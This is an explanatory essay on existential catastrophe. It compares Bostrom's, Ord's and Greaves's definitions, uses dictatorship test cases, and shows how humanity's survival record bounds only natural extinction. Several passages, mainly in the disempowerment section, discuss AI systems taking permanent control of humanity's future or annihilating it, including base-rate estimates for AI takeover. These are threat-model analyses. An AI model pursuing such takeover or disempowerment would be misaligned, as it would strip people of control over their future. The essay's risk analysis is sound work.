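# Existential catastrophe as lost potential, and what humanity's survival record leaves out

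## What is an existential catastrophe, and why does surviving not rule one out?

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys all or most of humanity's long-term potential, meaning how good its future could still be. Human extinction is the obvious example, but an existential catastrophe can also leave people alive. Civilisation could collapse and the survivors never rebuild it, or a regime could take over the world and become impossible to remove. Existential risk is the chance of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its present meaning in 2002, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, brought it to a wider public in 2020. The term now appears in most arguments about the dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI).

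Extinction and existential catastrophe are different things, so humanity's record of survival can't by itself show that the risk of existential catastrophe is low. Some people use that record to argue that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, through ice ages, eruptions and plagues, so they reason that the risk of dying out in any one century must be low. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more briefly that the base rate for human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the existential threat from technology ought to start from zero. The essay concedes that the past is a limited guide to the future, but it still draws a conclusion about existential threats from a premise about extinction.

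### The argument in statistical terms

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of similar cases, called the reference class. An insurer who wonders whether a 19-year-old will crash a car this year looks first at what share of 19-year-old drivers crashed last year. It is reasonable to ask for a base rate here too. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) cites research in which the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it.

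Choosing the reference class is difficult. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it to argue for eight weeks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals often died out after humans arrived on their continent. Both groups were reasoning from the past, and neither moved much towards the other.

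The survival argument also needs a hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of extinction is the same in every century, *h*, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. Two hundred thousand years is 2,000 centuries, so if *h* were 1%, humanity would have had about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting this long. A constant risk of 1% per century therefore looks very hard to believe, but a low enough *h* would make humanity's survival unsurprising.

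The highest hazard rate still reasonably compatible with humanity's survival record is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true rate could be anywhere between zero and that bound, and the bound itself depends on how much luck we are willing to assume. Therefore, "the base rate is zero, so start from zero" is a poor rule even for extinction, just as an insurer would not give away a new kind of policy because it had received no claims yet.

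### Two definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, for example, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom did not limit "terminal" to death, and his examples included a lifetime prison sentence for a person and permanent enslavement for a people. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second of these outcomes could happen without anyone dying.

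Bostrom restated the definition in 2013, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, with two changes. First, extinction now had to be premature, so the end of a civilisation that had lasted as long as physics allowed would not count. He had already written in 2002 that such an ending may be the best anyone can hope for. Second, the potential at stake became potential for *desirable* development, which builds a value judgement into the concept. Deciding which advanced futures are failures therefore requires some view of what is desirable, though Bostrom thought that some would be failures on most reasonable views.

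Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition doesn't mention extinction because that is just one way of destroying potential. The destruction need not be total. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the definitions, quotes Ord's explanation that a permanent collapse would count even if some minor kinds of flourishing, or a remote chance of recovery, remained. Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, but Convergence Analysis would prefer to write "the vast majority" of humanity's potential into the definition.

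The use of "potential" in the definition is itself disputed. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether expected value, the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures, would serve better. The survival argument fails on either approach, because people can live through an existential catastrophe on both. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, *Existential catastrophe*, humanity's potential can go unrealised even if the species survives indefinitely.

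### Two ways of dividing up the outcomes

Bostrom's 2013 classification is based on technological maturity, which he defined as having capabilities that give a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity can fail before it reaches maturity, in the way it reaches it, or afterwards, and Bostrom divides these failures into four classes.

**Human extinction** is the end of humanity before technological maturity.

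**Permanent stagnation** means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Bostrom gave it three subclasses. In *unrecovered collapse*, civilisation loses much of its present capability and never regains it. The 2002 paper suggests that a primitive society might be unable to recover because people have already used up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to extract. In *plateauing*, progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In *recurrent collapse*, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle.

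**Flawed realization** means that humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismally flawed way that can't be repaired. In the subclass *unconsummated realization*, humanity has the technology but almost nothing of value comes of it. This would fit one of Bostrom's earlier scenarios, in which a human mind copied into a computer makes itself smarter and smarter, stops anyone else from doing the same, and runs the world according to its own preferences. In *ephemeral realization*, things go well at first, but the good state is unsustainable from the outset and decays.

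In **subsequent ruination**, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but something later destroys those prospects permanently. The 2002 paper gives the example of conquest by a hostile alien civilisation in the distant future, a risk Bostrom was content to leave to later generations.

That paper had an earlier version of the scheme, with classes named bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, which correspond only roughly to the later ones. Bostrom guessed that a crunch (humanity lives on but never develops very far) was much less probable than a bang (sudden extinction). He thought shrieks, in which an advanced civilisation realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, were substantially probable. So from the start, one of the outcomes he took most seriously did not require extinction.

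Ord sorts catastrophes by what humanity gets locked into, meaning a state of affairs so entrenched that it is very unlikely ever to be reversed. In *The Precipice* the bad outcomes are a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and a world whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord further divides dystopias by whether they are wanted by nobody, by a small group that forces them on everyone else, or by the inhabitants themselves.

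The last kind need not look like a disaster to anyone living in it. Ord's examples, which Convergence Analysis quotes, include worlds that forever fail to recognise some serious injustice and worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion. Ord compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the damage to the rest of the child's life may already be done. By the same reasoning, permanently giving up further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state.

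The two schemes cover similar outcomes but divide them into different categories. The table shows how the categories correspond. Where neither author states a placement, it follows from the definitions.

| Outcome | Bostrom's class (2013) | Ord's outcome (2020) | Are people still alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out early | Human extinction | Extinction | No |
| Civilisation falls and nobody rebuilds it | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecoverable collapse | Yes |
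| Progress stops for good near today's level | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Unrecoverable dystopia, if most potential is lost | Yes |
| Mature technology, almost no value | Flawed realization | Unrecoverable dystopia | Possibly |
| A good mature civilisation is later ruined | Subsequent ruination | Whichever of the three describes the end state | Possibly |

### Where permanent disempowerment fits

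Permanent disempowerment, the outcome that figures most in arguments about AI, has no row of its own in the table. It means that humans survive but lose control of their future for good, for example to AI systems. Ord used chimpanzees to explain the worry in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. Chimpanzees are clever but still fundamentally at the mercy of humans, whose advantage is mental, not physical. If AI systems come to outperform people at almost every task, people might end up in the chimpanzees' position.

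In Ord's scheme this would normally be an unrecoverable dystopia. In Bostrom's, the category depends on what the AI systems do with their power. If they develop technology to its limits but produce little of value, the result is a flawed realization. If they hold development back, it is permanent stagnation. The same cause can also lead to different kinds of catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists badly programmed superintelligence both among the bangs, where the system annihilates humankind, and among the shrieks, where it takes over and pursues the faulty goals it was given. Humanity's survival record has some bearing on only the first of these.

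Disempowerment is also not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Freitas-Groff, who looked for base rates for extinction and for AI systems taking control of resources, calls extinction narrower than existential risk because it leaves out permanent disempowerment. He calls takeover broader because it could in theory increase human potential. Some people would welcome a future run by AI systems that looked after them well, but whether it would count as an existential catastrophe depends on how much of humanity's potential had been lost.

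He averaged his reference classes in different ways and got mean probabilities of roughly 0.03% to 4% for human extinction caused by AI by 2070, and about 16% to 26% for AI control over the resources that humans now command. He calls the exercise rough, and several of his classes are only loosely relevant (one is the rate at which manufacturers recall defective products). I would not put weight on the particular figures, and neither does he, but the gap between them is what one would expect if taking control is easier than killing everybody.

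### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom and Ord both mean "humanity" in a broad sense. Bostrom's term is Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord says "humanity", but Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him explaining that he does not mean to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. He also does not think that only humans matter. He names humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, and so the only ones known to be able to steer the future towards what is good. If people one day give rise to new kinds of moral agents, he says, the word should cover them too.

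The broad definition of "humanity" is practical because *Homo sapiens* may well evolve or deliberately change into something else over very long periods. Under a narrow definition, that transition would be an extinction and hence a catastrophe, however well it went, rather than only if something of great value were lost in the transition.

If AI systems killed every human being and carried on by themselves, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but intelligent life that originated on Earth would not. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a case of this sort, in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, and classifies it as flawed realization. His 2002 paper classifies the annihilation of humankind by a superintelligence as extinction. Despite the different classifications, both cases count as existential catastrophes, though that verdict would not necessarily apply if the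 successors' lives went well. "Extinction" in a risk estimate can therefore mean the end of a species or the end of a whole lineage of minds, while the survival record covers the species and its ancestors.

### Why a ceiling on extinction is no ceiling on catastrophe

With the definitions in place, the logical point is short. Every premature extinction of humanity is an existential catastrophe, but not every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Over any given period, then:

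P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(existential catastrophe without extinction)

The last term cannot be negative, so the probability of extinction is at most the probability of existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the survival record shows that the probability of extinction this century is at most 0.1%. The first term on the right is then small, but the second could still be 0.01%, 10% or 60%, so an upper limit on the probability of extinction does not limit the total probability of existential catastrophe.

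Because extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, anyone who thinks extinction has at least a 3% chance must give existential catastrophe at least a 3% chance too. Evidence that extinction is likely is therefore also evidence that existential catastrophe is likely. But to conclude that existential catastrophe is unlikely because extinction is, one must also assume that the existential catastrophes people would survive are unlikely.

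The first claim, that every extinction is a catastrophe, holds only if the extinction is premature, ends humanity in the broad sense, and cuts off a future worth having. Bostrom noted that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. Most people in this debate accept that these conditions hold. Denying that they do wouldn't help the survival argument, because extinction and catastrophe would then be even less closely linked.

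For all but the last twelve thousand years or so, everyone lived by foraging. When Fitch asked for existential catastrophes that do not wipe out the species, Ord's first example was a disaster that ruins the environment and reduces people to foragers forever. Humanity therefore built up well over nine-tenths of its survival record in a condition that Ord would call a catastrophe if it were permanent. On Bostrom's definition, even never developing an advanced civilisation would have been an existential disaster. If humanity had foraged contentedly for another million years, it would have survived but lost nearly all of the potential that his definition is about.

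A defender of the survival argument can fairly reply that the other outcomes, such as permanent collapse or a machine takeover, have not happened so far either. But this is a new argument and needs its own calculation. Most of the 200,000 years cannot be counted in it, because civilisation cannot collapse before it exists and nobody could have lost control to advanced AI in the Stone Age.

People who take the risks seriously also often conflate existential catastrophe with extinction. The review article *Extinction of the human species* cites Bostrom's 2013 definition and mentions irrecoverable collapse and dystopia, but then says it will use "existential risk" for scenarios that relate to extinction. This is harmless in a review of extinction that states its choice openly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups about "existential catastrophe", which it defined as extinction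 or unrecoverable collapse. Collapse meant a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition would exclude a rich world of a few billion people that AI systems ran for their own ends.

Even "extinction" can be defined in different ways. The same institute's 2022 forecasting tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute about the tournament, notes that Ord's definition is strictly broader than the tournament's, which is nearly right. The exception is a case where a few thousand people survive and their descendants rebuild everything, which would count as extinction in the tournament but not as an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition.

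### What Bostrom accepted about the survival record

In the 2013 paper, Bostrom accepted that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, and that this makes it unlikely, on the face of it, that one of them will wipe it out in the next hundred. Studies of asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions supported this conclusion. But he denied that the same reasoning applies to the new kinds of risk that people are now creating, because humanity has no track record of surviving those. Its long survival therefore gives no strong grounds for confidence about the future as a whole.

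Bostrom had been more guarded in 2002. He argued that even if natural disasters wiped out all life on most Earth-like planets, any observers would still find themselves on one of the planets that escaped, with an unbroken history behind them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only histories that leave observers can be observed. He left open how much it weakens the argument from humanity's survival record, since the theory needed to settle the question did not yet exist.

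Ord makes the same distinction between old and new hazards. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *The Precipice*, he says natural risks have been around for all 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, or longer under a broader definition of human. He told Fitch that the risks humanity poses to itself rose above that natural background only in the twentieth century, with the atomic bomb.

This objection is separate from the one about definitions, and either would be enough to show that humanity's long survival doesn't establish that we are safe from AI. If advanced AI had existed since the Stone Age, our survival would be good evidence that it does not kill everyone, but we would still need to know whether the survivors had any control. Humans have also spent almost no time alongside machines that rival them, so the record would be weak evidence even if extinction were the only outcome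 worth fearing.

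## When has humanity's potential been lost?

To say that humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, we need to know what would count as one. Extinction is easy to recognise, but whether an outcome that people survive counts depends on what "humanity's potential" means. Philosophers have defined the phrase in several ways, and the same event can count under one definition but not another. Most of their test cases involve a world dictatorship, which could leave everyone alive and do most of its harm by lasting a long time.

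### Two dictatorships

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins with a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, leaving no chance of escape. Thousands of years later, ash from a supervolcano makes farming impossible for decades, and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the existential catastrophe happened when the regime became secure, thousands of years before the eruption. By then humanity had already lost most of what it could have had, and something was bound to wipe it out eventually. Defining "existential catastrophe" as extinction would instead date the catastrophe to the eruption.

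A graph makes the point clearer. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, plots the value of humanity at each moment, *v*(*t*), against time. The value of the whole future is then the area under the curve from now until humanity's end at time *τ*:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

The takeover pushes the curve down to almost nothing and keeps it there, so the eruption only cuts off a stretch where the curve was already very low. Bostrom's definition also identifies the takeover as the existential catastrophe, as intended, because the takeover permanently and drastically destroys humanity's potential.

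His definition gives no clear answer about a second regime, which is the same except that humanity has a slight chance of escaping. This takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, since we would have the same reasons to prevent it. But if people then escape and recover, the loss of potential wasn't permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that "causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where "value" means whatever is worth caring about.

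On this definition the second takeover is a catastrophe from the start, because it makes a good future very unlikely. It still counts as one if humanity later escapes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat the escape as a separate event of the opposite kind, an existential eucatastrophe, after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They suggest that the origin of life was probably one. If the last hope of escape disappears instead, they count that as a second existential catastrophe.

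### Value lost and expected value lost

Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, asks whether the definition should refer to expected value or to value actually lost. Under the second option, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that fraction against the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly.

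Under this definition, nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe. If the regime has a 1% chance of falling soon, there is a 1% chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. This is awkward but not absurd, since we can still discuss the risk of a catastrophe before it happens and try to reduce that risk.

A stranger consequence is that a small action can be an existential catastrophe. Suppose you help somebody across the road, which slightly changes who meets whom and therefore who is later born. A century later, one of the people born as a result sets up a permanent world dictatorship. Your help led to the loss of most of the future's value, so it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but perhaps harmless, because nobody could have foreseen it and refusing to help was just as likely to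 end badly.

Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would exclude the case, but it would also exclude the standard examples, since nearly all the harm of a collapse or a takeover falls on later generations. Another option is to count a loss only if it was reasonably predictable, though she suggests that it is then simpler to define the catastrophe by expected value.

Her condition compares two drops in expected value. Write E(V) for the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C(V) for its expected value if event *C* happens, and E_X(V) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. *C* is an existential catastrophe if

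E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

The loss from the event must be more than a fraction α of the loss from immediate extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α but says that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't regard the vagueness of α as a fault, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

The formula works only if the future is expected to be better than extinction. If it were expected to be worse, the right-hand side would be negative, and an event that changed nothing would pass the test. Greaves assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad. She acknowledges that some people disagree, for instance because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. She says they would probably need another benchmark.

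Her version of the second regime, Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch, has a 1% chance of being overthrown. Advanced technology makes it highly likely to last until humanity dies out. We can put illustrative numbers on it. Let immediate extinction be worth 0 and the best future open to humanity 100, and suppose that the expected value before the takeover is 50. Living under the regime until the end is worth 1 in total. If the regime falls, humanity's prospects return to 50. The takeover then reduces expected value to

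0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49

This is a loss of about 97% of the original 50, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whichever threshold we choose. The threshold matters when escape is more likely. The takeover stops qualifying once the chance of escape exceeds about 8% if α is 90%, or about 49% if α is 50%.

The same numbers cast some doubt on what Cotton-Barratt and Ord say about a second catastrophe. If the hope of escape vanishes, expected value falls from 1.49 to 1, a loss of about a third of what remained, which is below both thresholds. Most of the remaining value would go, as they claim, only if life under the regime is worth much less than the 1% hope of leaving it. The supervolcano that ends their first regime does pass Greaves's test, provided that life under the regime was worth something, because extinction destroys everything that was left. Since the test measures each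 loss against what remains, an event can count as an existential catastrophe even when the takeover has left very little to lose.

### Finding out is different from bringing about

Expected value depends on probabilities, so the definition has to specify whose probabilities they are. One candidate is evidential probability, which is roughly how confident a person ought to be given their evidence. But defining a catastrophe as a collapse in this person's expectations would miss some catastrophes. Extinction would kill the person without first making them pessimistic, and some takeovers would leave people hopeful when they had no reason to be.

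Greaves describes such a takeover in a case called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship seizes the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows. Suppose the public then discovers the truth. Intuitively, the existential catastrophe happened when the regime took over, not when people found out that it was permanent.

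Whether the definition agrees depends on how we calculate the expected value "if *C* happens". The usual method is conditioning, in which we revise every probability as if we had learned that *C* was true. Suppose people at first thought there was a 10% chance that the regime was permanent. With the values used above, the expected value was 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1 = 45.1. If they then discovered compelling evidence that the regime was permanent, the 10% might rise to 99%, which would lower the expected value to 1.49. By this method, the discovery itself would be an existential catastrophe.

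The alternative is counterfactual imaging, in which we ask what the world would be like if the discovery happened, rather than what we would believe on learning of it. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent. We therefore move the probability of each possible world without the discovery to worlds that have it but are otherwise as similar as cause and effect allow. This doesn't change whether the regime is permanent, and where the regime is fragile, the evidence people found is misleading. The chance of permanence stays at 10% and expected value stays at 45.1, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

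Greaves takes the distinction from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory in which one choice is good evidence that a box contains a lot of money but doesn't cause the money to be there. She weakly prefers imaging. Counting the discovery as a catastrophe would probably do no practical harm, because people could hardly reduce their chance of bad news about the regime without also reducing their chance of good news.

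However, imaging does not settle when the catastrophe in Secret lock-in took place, because the answer also depends on how we describe the event. A permanent AI-backed takeover would have eliminated almost all expected value. But suppose that people beforehand rightly thought, on their evidence, that any takeover had only a 10% chance of being permanent. Then an event described only as "a takeover" would have lowered expected value from 50 to 45.1, or by about 10%, which is far too little to count as an existential catastrophe. People living under the regime know that a takeover has happened, but not that it is permanent.

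Evidential probabilities also give odd results for events that everyone knows about. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010, the evidence available in 2023 would include it, so supposing that it happened would not change the probabilities. Greaves suggests judging the event by the probabilities that held before it occurred.

Using objective probabilities, which exist whether or not anybody knows them, would avoid both difficulties. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had these in mind. An existential catastrophe then occurs between two dates if expected value, calculated from these probabilities, falls far enough between them. The secret takeover counts as a catastrophe as soon as it makes the regime permanent, and its later discovery doesn't, because the chance of recovery was already close to zero.

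It is unclear which chances these are. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens has a probability of 1 all along, and nothing could lower expected value. The definition therefore needs the kind of chance people have in mind when they discuss politics. President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and that claim could be sensible even in a deterministic universe. But physics, biology and social science describe the world at different levels, and the same event may have a different chance at each level. Greaves finds it hard to say which level's chances the definition should use, so on balance she prefers evidential probabilities.

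### Three readings of "potential"

In *The Precipice*, Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of potential rather than expected value. Humanity's potential, as he is quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, is the set of all possible futures that remain open to us, including those we don't yet have the means to achieve. In a review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Kritika Maheshwari points out that this set must include futures full of war, genocide and mass suffering, which it would be a relief to lose. Maheshwari thinks this is easy to fix by counting only the good futures. But a set of futures is not a quantity, so we still need a way to measure how much potential it represents. Greaves examines three ways to do this.

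In the most literal sense, humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible. An existential catastrophe would be a drastic fall in that value. The value can only stay the same or fall, since a future that has become impossible can't become possible again.

She rejects this reading for two reasons. First, perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, there is a tiny chance that a random quantum fluctuation would put humanity back together. If that counts as a possible future, not even extinction destroys any potential. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring probabilities back into the definition, because "realistic" would have to mean "probable enough".

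Second, the reading gives the wrong answer about Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, because people might still overthrow the regime and achieve it. The reading therefore implies that humanity has lost no potential, even though the tyranny has a 99% chance of being permanent.

We could also equate potential with expected value. The takeover then destroys 97% of it, as we have seen, and defining existential catastrophe by potential becomes the same as defining it by expected value.

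The remaining option is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This might look like the best match for the ordinary word. A gifted student who never studies still has potential, because we are thinking of what would happen if the student worked. But for Greaves that is exactly what is wrong with it. Many existential catastrophes are catastrophes because people will *not* act well. If everyone followed the best possible policy, the dictators would give up power, so the dictatorship costs humanity little or no potential. (This assumes that the dictators are part of the "humanity" whose good behaviour we are imagining. If only their subjects behave well, the regime might be just as secure as before.)

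The table applies each reading to the same takeover. It assumes that the best possible conduct would have led to a future worth 90 and that the dictators are included.

| What "potential" means | Before the takeover | After it | Share lost | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | 0% | No |
| Expected value | 50 | 1.49 | 97% | Yes |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 90 | about 90 | about 0% | No |

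The readings can also disagree in the opposite direction. In Forethought's *Better futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives an example, close to his own views, in which humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, but the future it should then expect is less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If those figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. An event that permanently guaranteed a safe, tolerable world worth 10 would reduce the value of the best possible future by 90%, from 100 to 10, but raise the expected value from 8 to 10. Someone who thinks of potential as the best we could do would probably call this a catastrophe, while someone who goes by expected value would call it a slight improvement.

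People may disagree about whether plateauing, or a society that is comfortable but never gets much better, is an existential catastrophe because they have different expectations about the future. A pessimist who measures potential by expected value will think these outcomes lose less, because they already expected the future to be less valuable.

Ord knew the term could be read in different ways. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes him as making "a deliberate choice" not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. According to Greaves, he considers the best possible future and the best possible policy in a note to the book. His earlier paper with Cotton-Barratt gives two general reasons for not insisting on precision: the various definitions usually agree, and a simple wording helps more people understand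 the idea. Leaving the thresholds vague also lets him include a collapse with some remote chance of recovery, which would not count if potential were strictly the best future still possible.

This is a sensible policy for a book mainly about asteroids, pandemics and AI. It is less helpful for counting past existential catastrophes, because every unusual case then has to be classified as one or not. Greaves would leave "potential" out of the official definition, since she thinks it is best understood as expected value.

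### How much, and for how long?

A threshold makes sense if most futures fall clearly on one side or the other. Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the likely scenarios probably don't divide this way. For example, groups with different values might split up the resources of space and use some of them well and others badly. The value of the whole future would then be somewhere in the middle, depending on which groups got which resources.

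The paper illustrates the problem with a choice about whether to form a strong world government. Without one, there is a 1% chance that terrorists will use advanced bioweapons to kill everybody this century. With one, that risk is zero, but the government is more authoritarian and reduces cultural and moral diversity, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Forming the government therefore makes things worse, but the loss of about 4% is far below a threshold of 50% or 90%, so somebody who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophes would still choose it.

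Convergence Analysis would call such a loss a "non-existential trajectory change", but stresses that this does not mean it is unimportant. The 2026 paper proposes giving priority to a much wider class of events, those where the surrounding decisions change expected value by at least 0.1%. If the value of possible futures varies continuously, as the paper argues, some outcomes will lie close to any threshold we choose, and whether they count as existential catastrophes will be somewhat arbitrary.

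Greaves's inequality concerns how large a loss is and does not mention how long it lasts. A case called Short-lived astronomical suffering shows why one might want to add duration. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures all of them throughout their lives. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. If there are enough victims, this reduces expected value by as much as extinction would, so it satisfies the inequality even though humanity's prospects from 2200 onwards are as good as they ever were.

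Greaves excludes the case by requiring the loss to be permanent. The condition needs careful wording, because in one sense even this loss is permanent. It will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large fraction of the value that the future had in the 2020s. The condition must also require that, at each later date, a large fraction of the expected value of the future from then on is gone. That would not be true in 2200.

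Greaves has a practical reason for adopting a definition that leaves out one of the worst events imaginable. The event is unrealistic, and the realistic dangers that people worry about would all reduce welfare across the whole of humanity's future, so requiring the loss to be permanent directs attention to them. She therefore prefers to define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity, although she thinks a definition in terms of value actually lost is a reasonable alternative.

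Requiring the loss to be permanent could bring back the problem that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to use expected value. If people do overthrow the dictatorship, the loss wasn't permanent. For the takeover to still count as a catastrophe, we have to take "permanent" to mean that, at the time of the takeover, humanity's prospects could be expected to be far worse at every later date.

Ord's wording varies on whether an existential catastrophe can leave any chance of recovery. *The Precipice* allows for a remote chance, while the later *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes existential catastrophes as events that "rule out the chance of a subsequent recovery". Taken literally, that phrase would mean that a dictatorship with even a 1% chance of falling is not an existential catastrophe.

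### What an observer could know

Any human who asks whether *Homo sapiens* has died out can be sure that it hasn't. We can't rule out the other outcomes this way, because whether they have happened depends on the future. If we go by value actually lost, we would need to know how the rest of history turns out. If we go by objective chances, we would need to know how likely recovery really is, which the public in Secret lock-in does not know. On the best-future reading, we would need to know what is still possible.

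Evidential probabilities require less, since they depend only on the evidence people have. Observers could in principle work out that a certain kind of takeover would be an existential catastrophe, but they might not know that the takeover they are living under is of that kind.

*Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that dystopias their inhabitants want would be especially hard to notice, since they could begin without any sudden rise in deaths or economic damage. Maheshwari asks a related question, which is how we would establish that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hasn't already done so.

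There can also be a long delay between a catastrophe and its effects. When Ord estimates the risk from climate change over the next hundred years, he means the chance of passing the point of no return in that time, even if the disaster comes much later. People might live for generations after that point with their cities and institutions intact. We have good reason to doubt that humanity has already passed a point of no return, but that judgement rests partly on a forecast of what people will still be able to do, whereas we know that humanity is not extinct simply because we are here.

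## How tightly does the survival record bound the risk of extinction?

The survival argument is strongest when applied only to extinction from natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded from humanity's 200,000 years of survival that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, those limits come to about 0.1% and 0.7%.

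Nobody can directly measure the rate of human extinction from natural hazards, since *Homo sapiens* has never gone extinct. Adding up the probabilities of known hazards would leave out any that nobody has thought of. An estimate based on how long humanity has survived covers unknown hazards too, because they would also have ended the record if they had caused extinction.

### From survival to a bound

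Let *μ* be the hazard rate of extinction per year, and suppose that it stays constant, which fits the fossil record of many other groups of species fairly well. As with the rate per century earlier, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *μ*)ᵗ, which for a small *μ* is almost exactly

P(humanity lasts at least t years) = e^(−μt)

We know *t* but not *μ*, so we use the formula in reverse and ask how probable our survival would have been at each possible rate. This probability is called the likelihood of *μ*. A rate of one in a hundred million a year, for example, would have given humans a 99.8% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use that rate as their baseline and look for the rate whose likelihood is only a tenth as large. The baseline's likelihood is so close to 1 that we can ignore it:

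e^(−μt) = 0.1, so μ = ln(10) / t = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 0.0000115

That is 1 in 87,000 a year. For the stricter standard of one in a million, we replace ln(10) with ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, and get 1 in 14,000. At rates this low, multiplying by 100 gives the risk per century.

Doubling the length of the record halves the bound, so the bound depends on when we start counting. The table gives the bounds for four starting points, with the risk per century in brackets.

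| Start of the record | Years | Relative likelihood of 0.1 | Relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 a year (0.12%) | 1 in 14,000 a year (0.69%) |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 23,000 (0.44%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 (0.04%) | 1 in 43,000 (0.23%) |
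| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 (0.01%) | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) |

The two-million-year record gives the lowest bounds but requires the boldest assumption, that we share an extinction rate with our distant predecessors. For much of that time the genus *Homo* contained several species, and it survived even though some of them died out. A genus with several species is harder to wipe out than a single species, and *Homo sapiens* is now the only one left. The 200,000-year figures are therefore a safer guide to our prospects.

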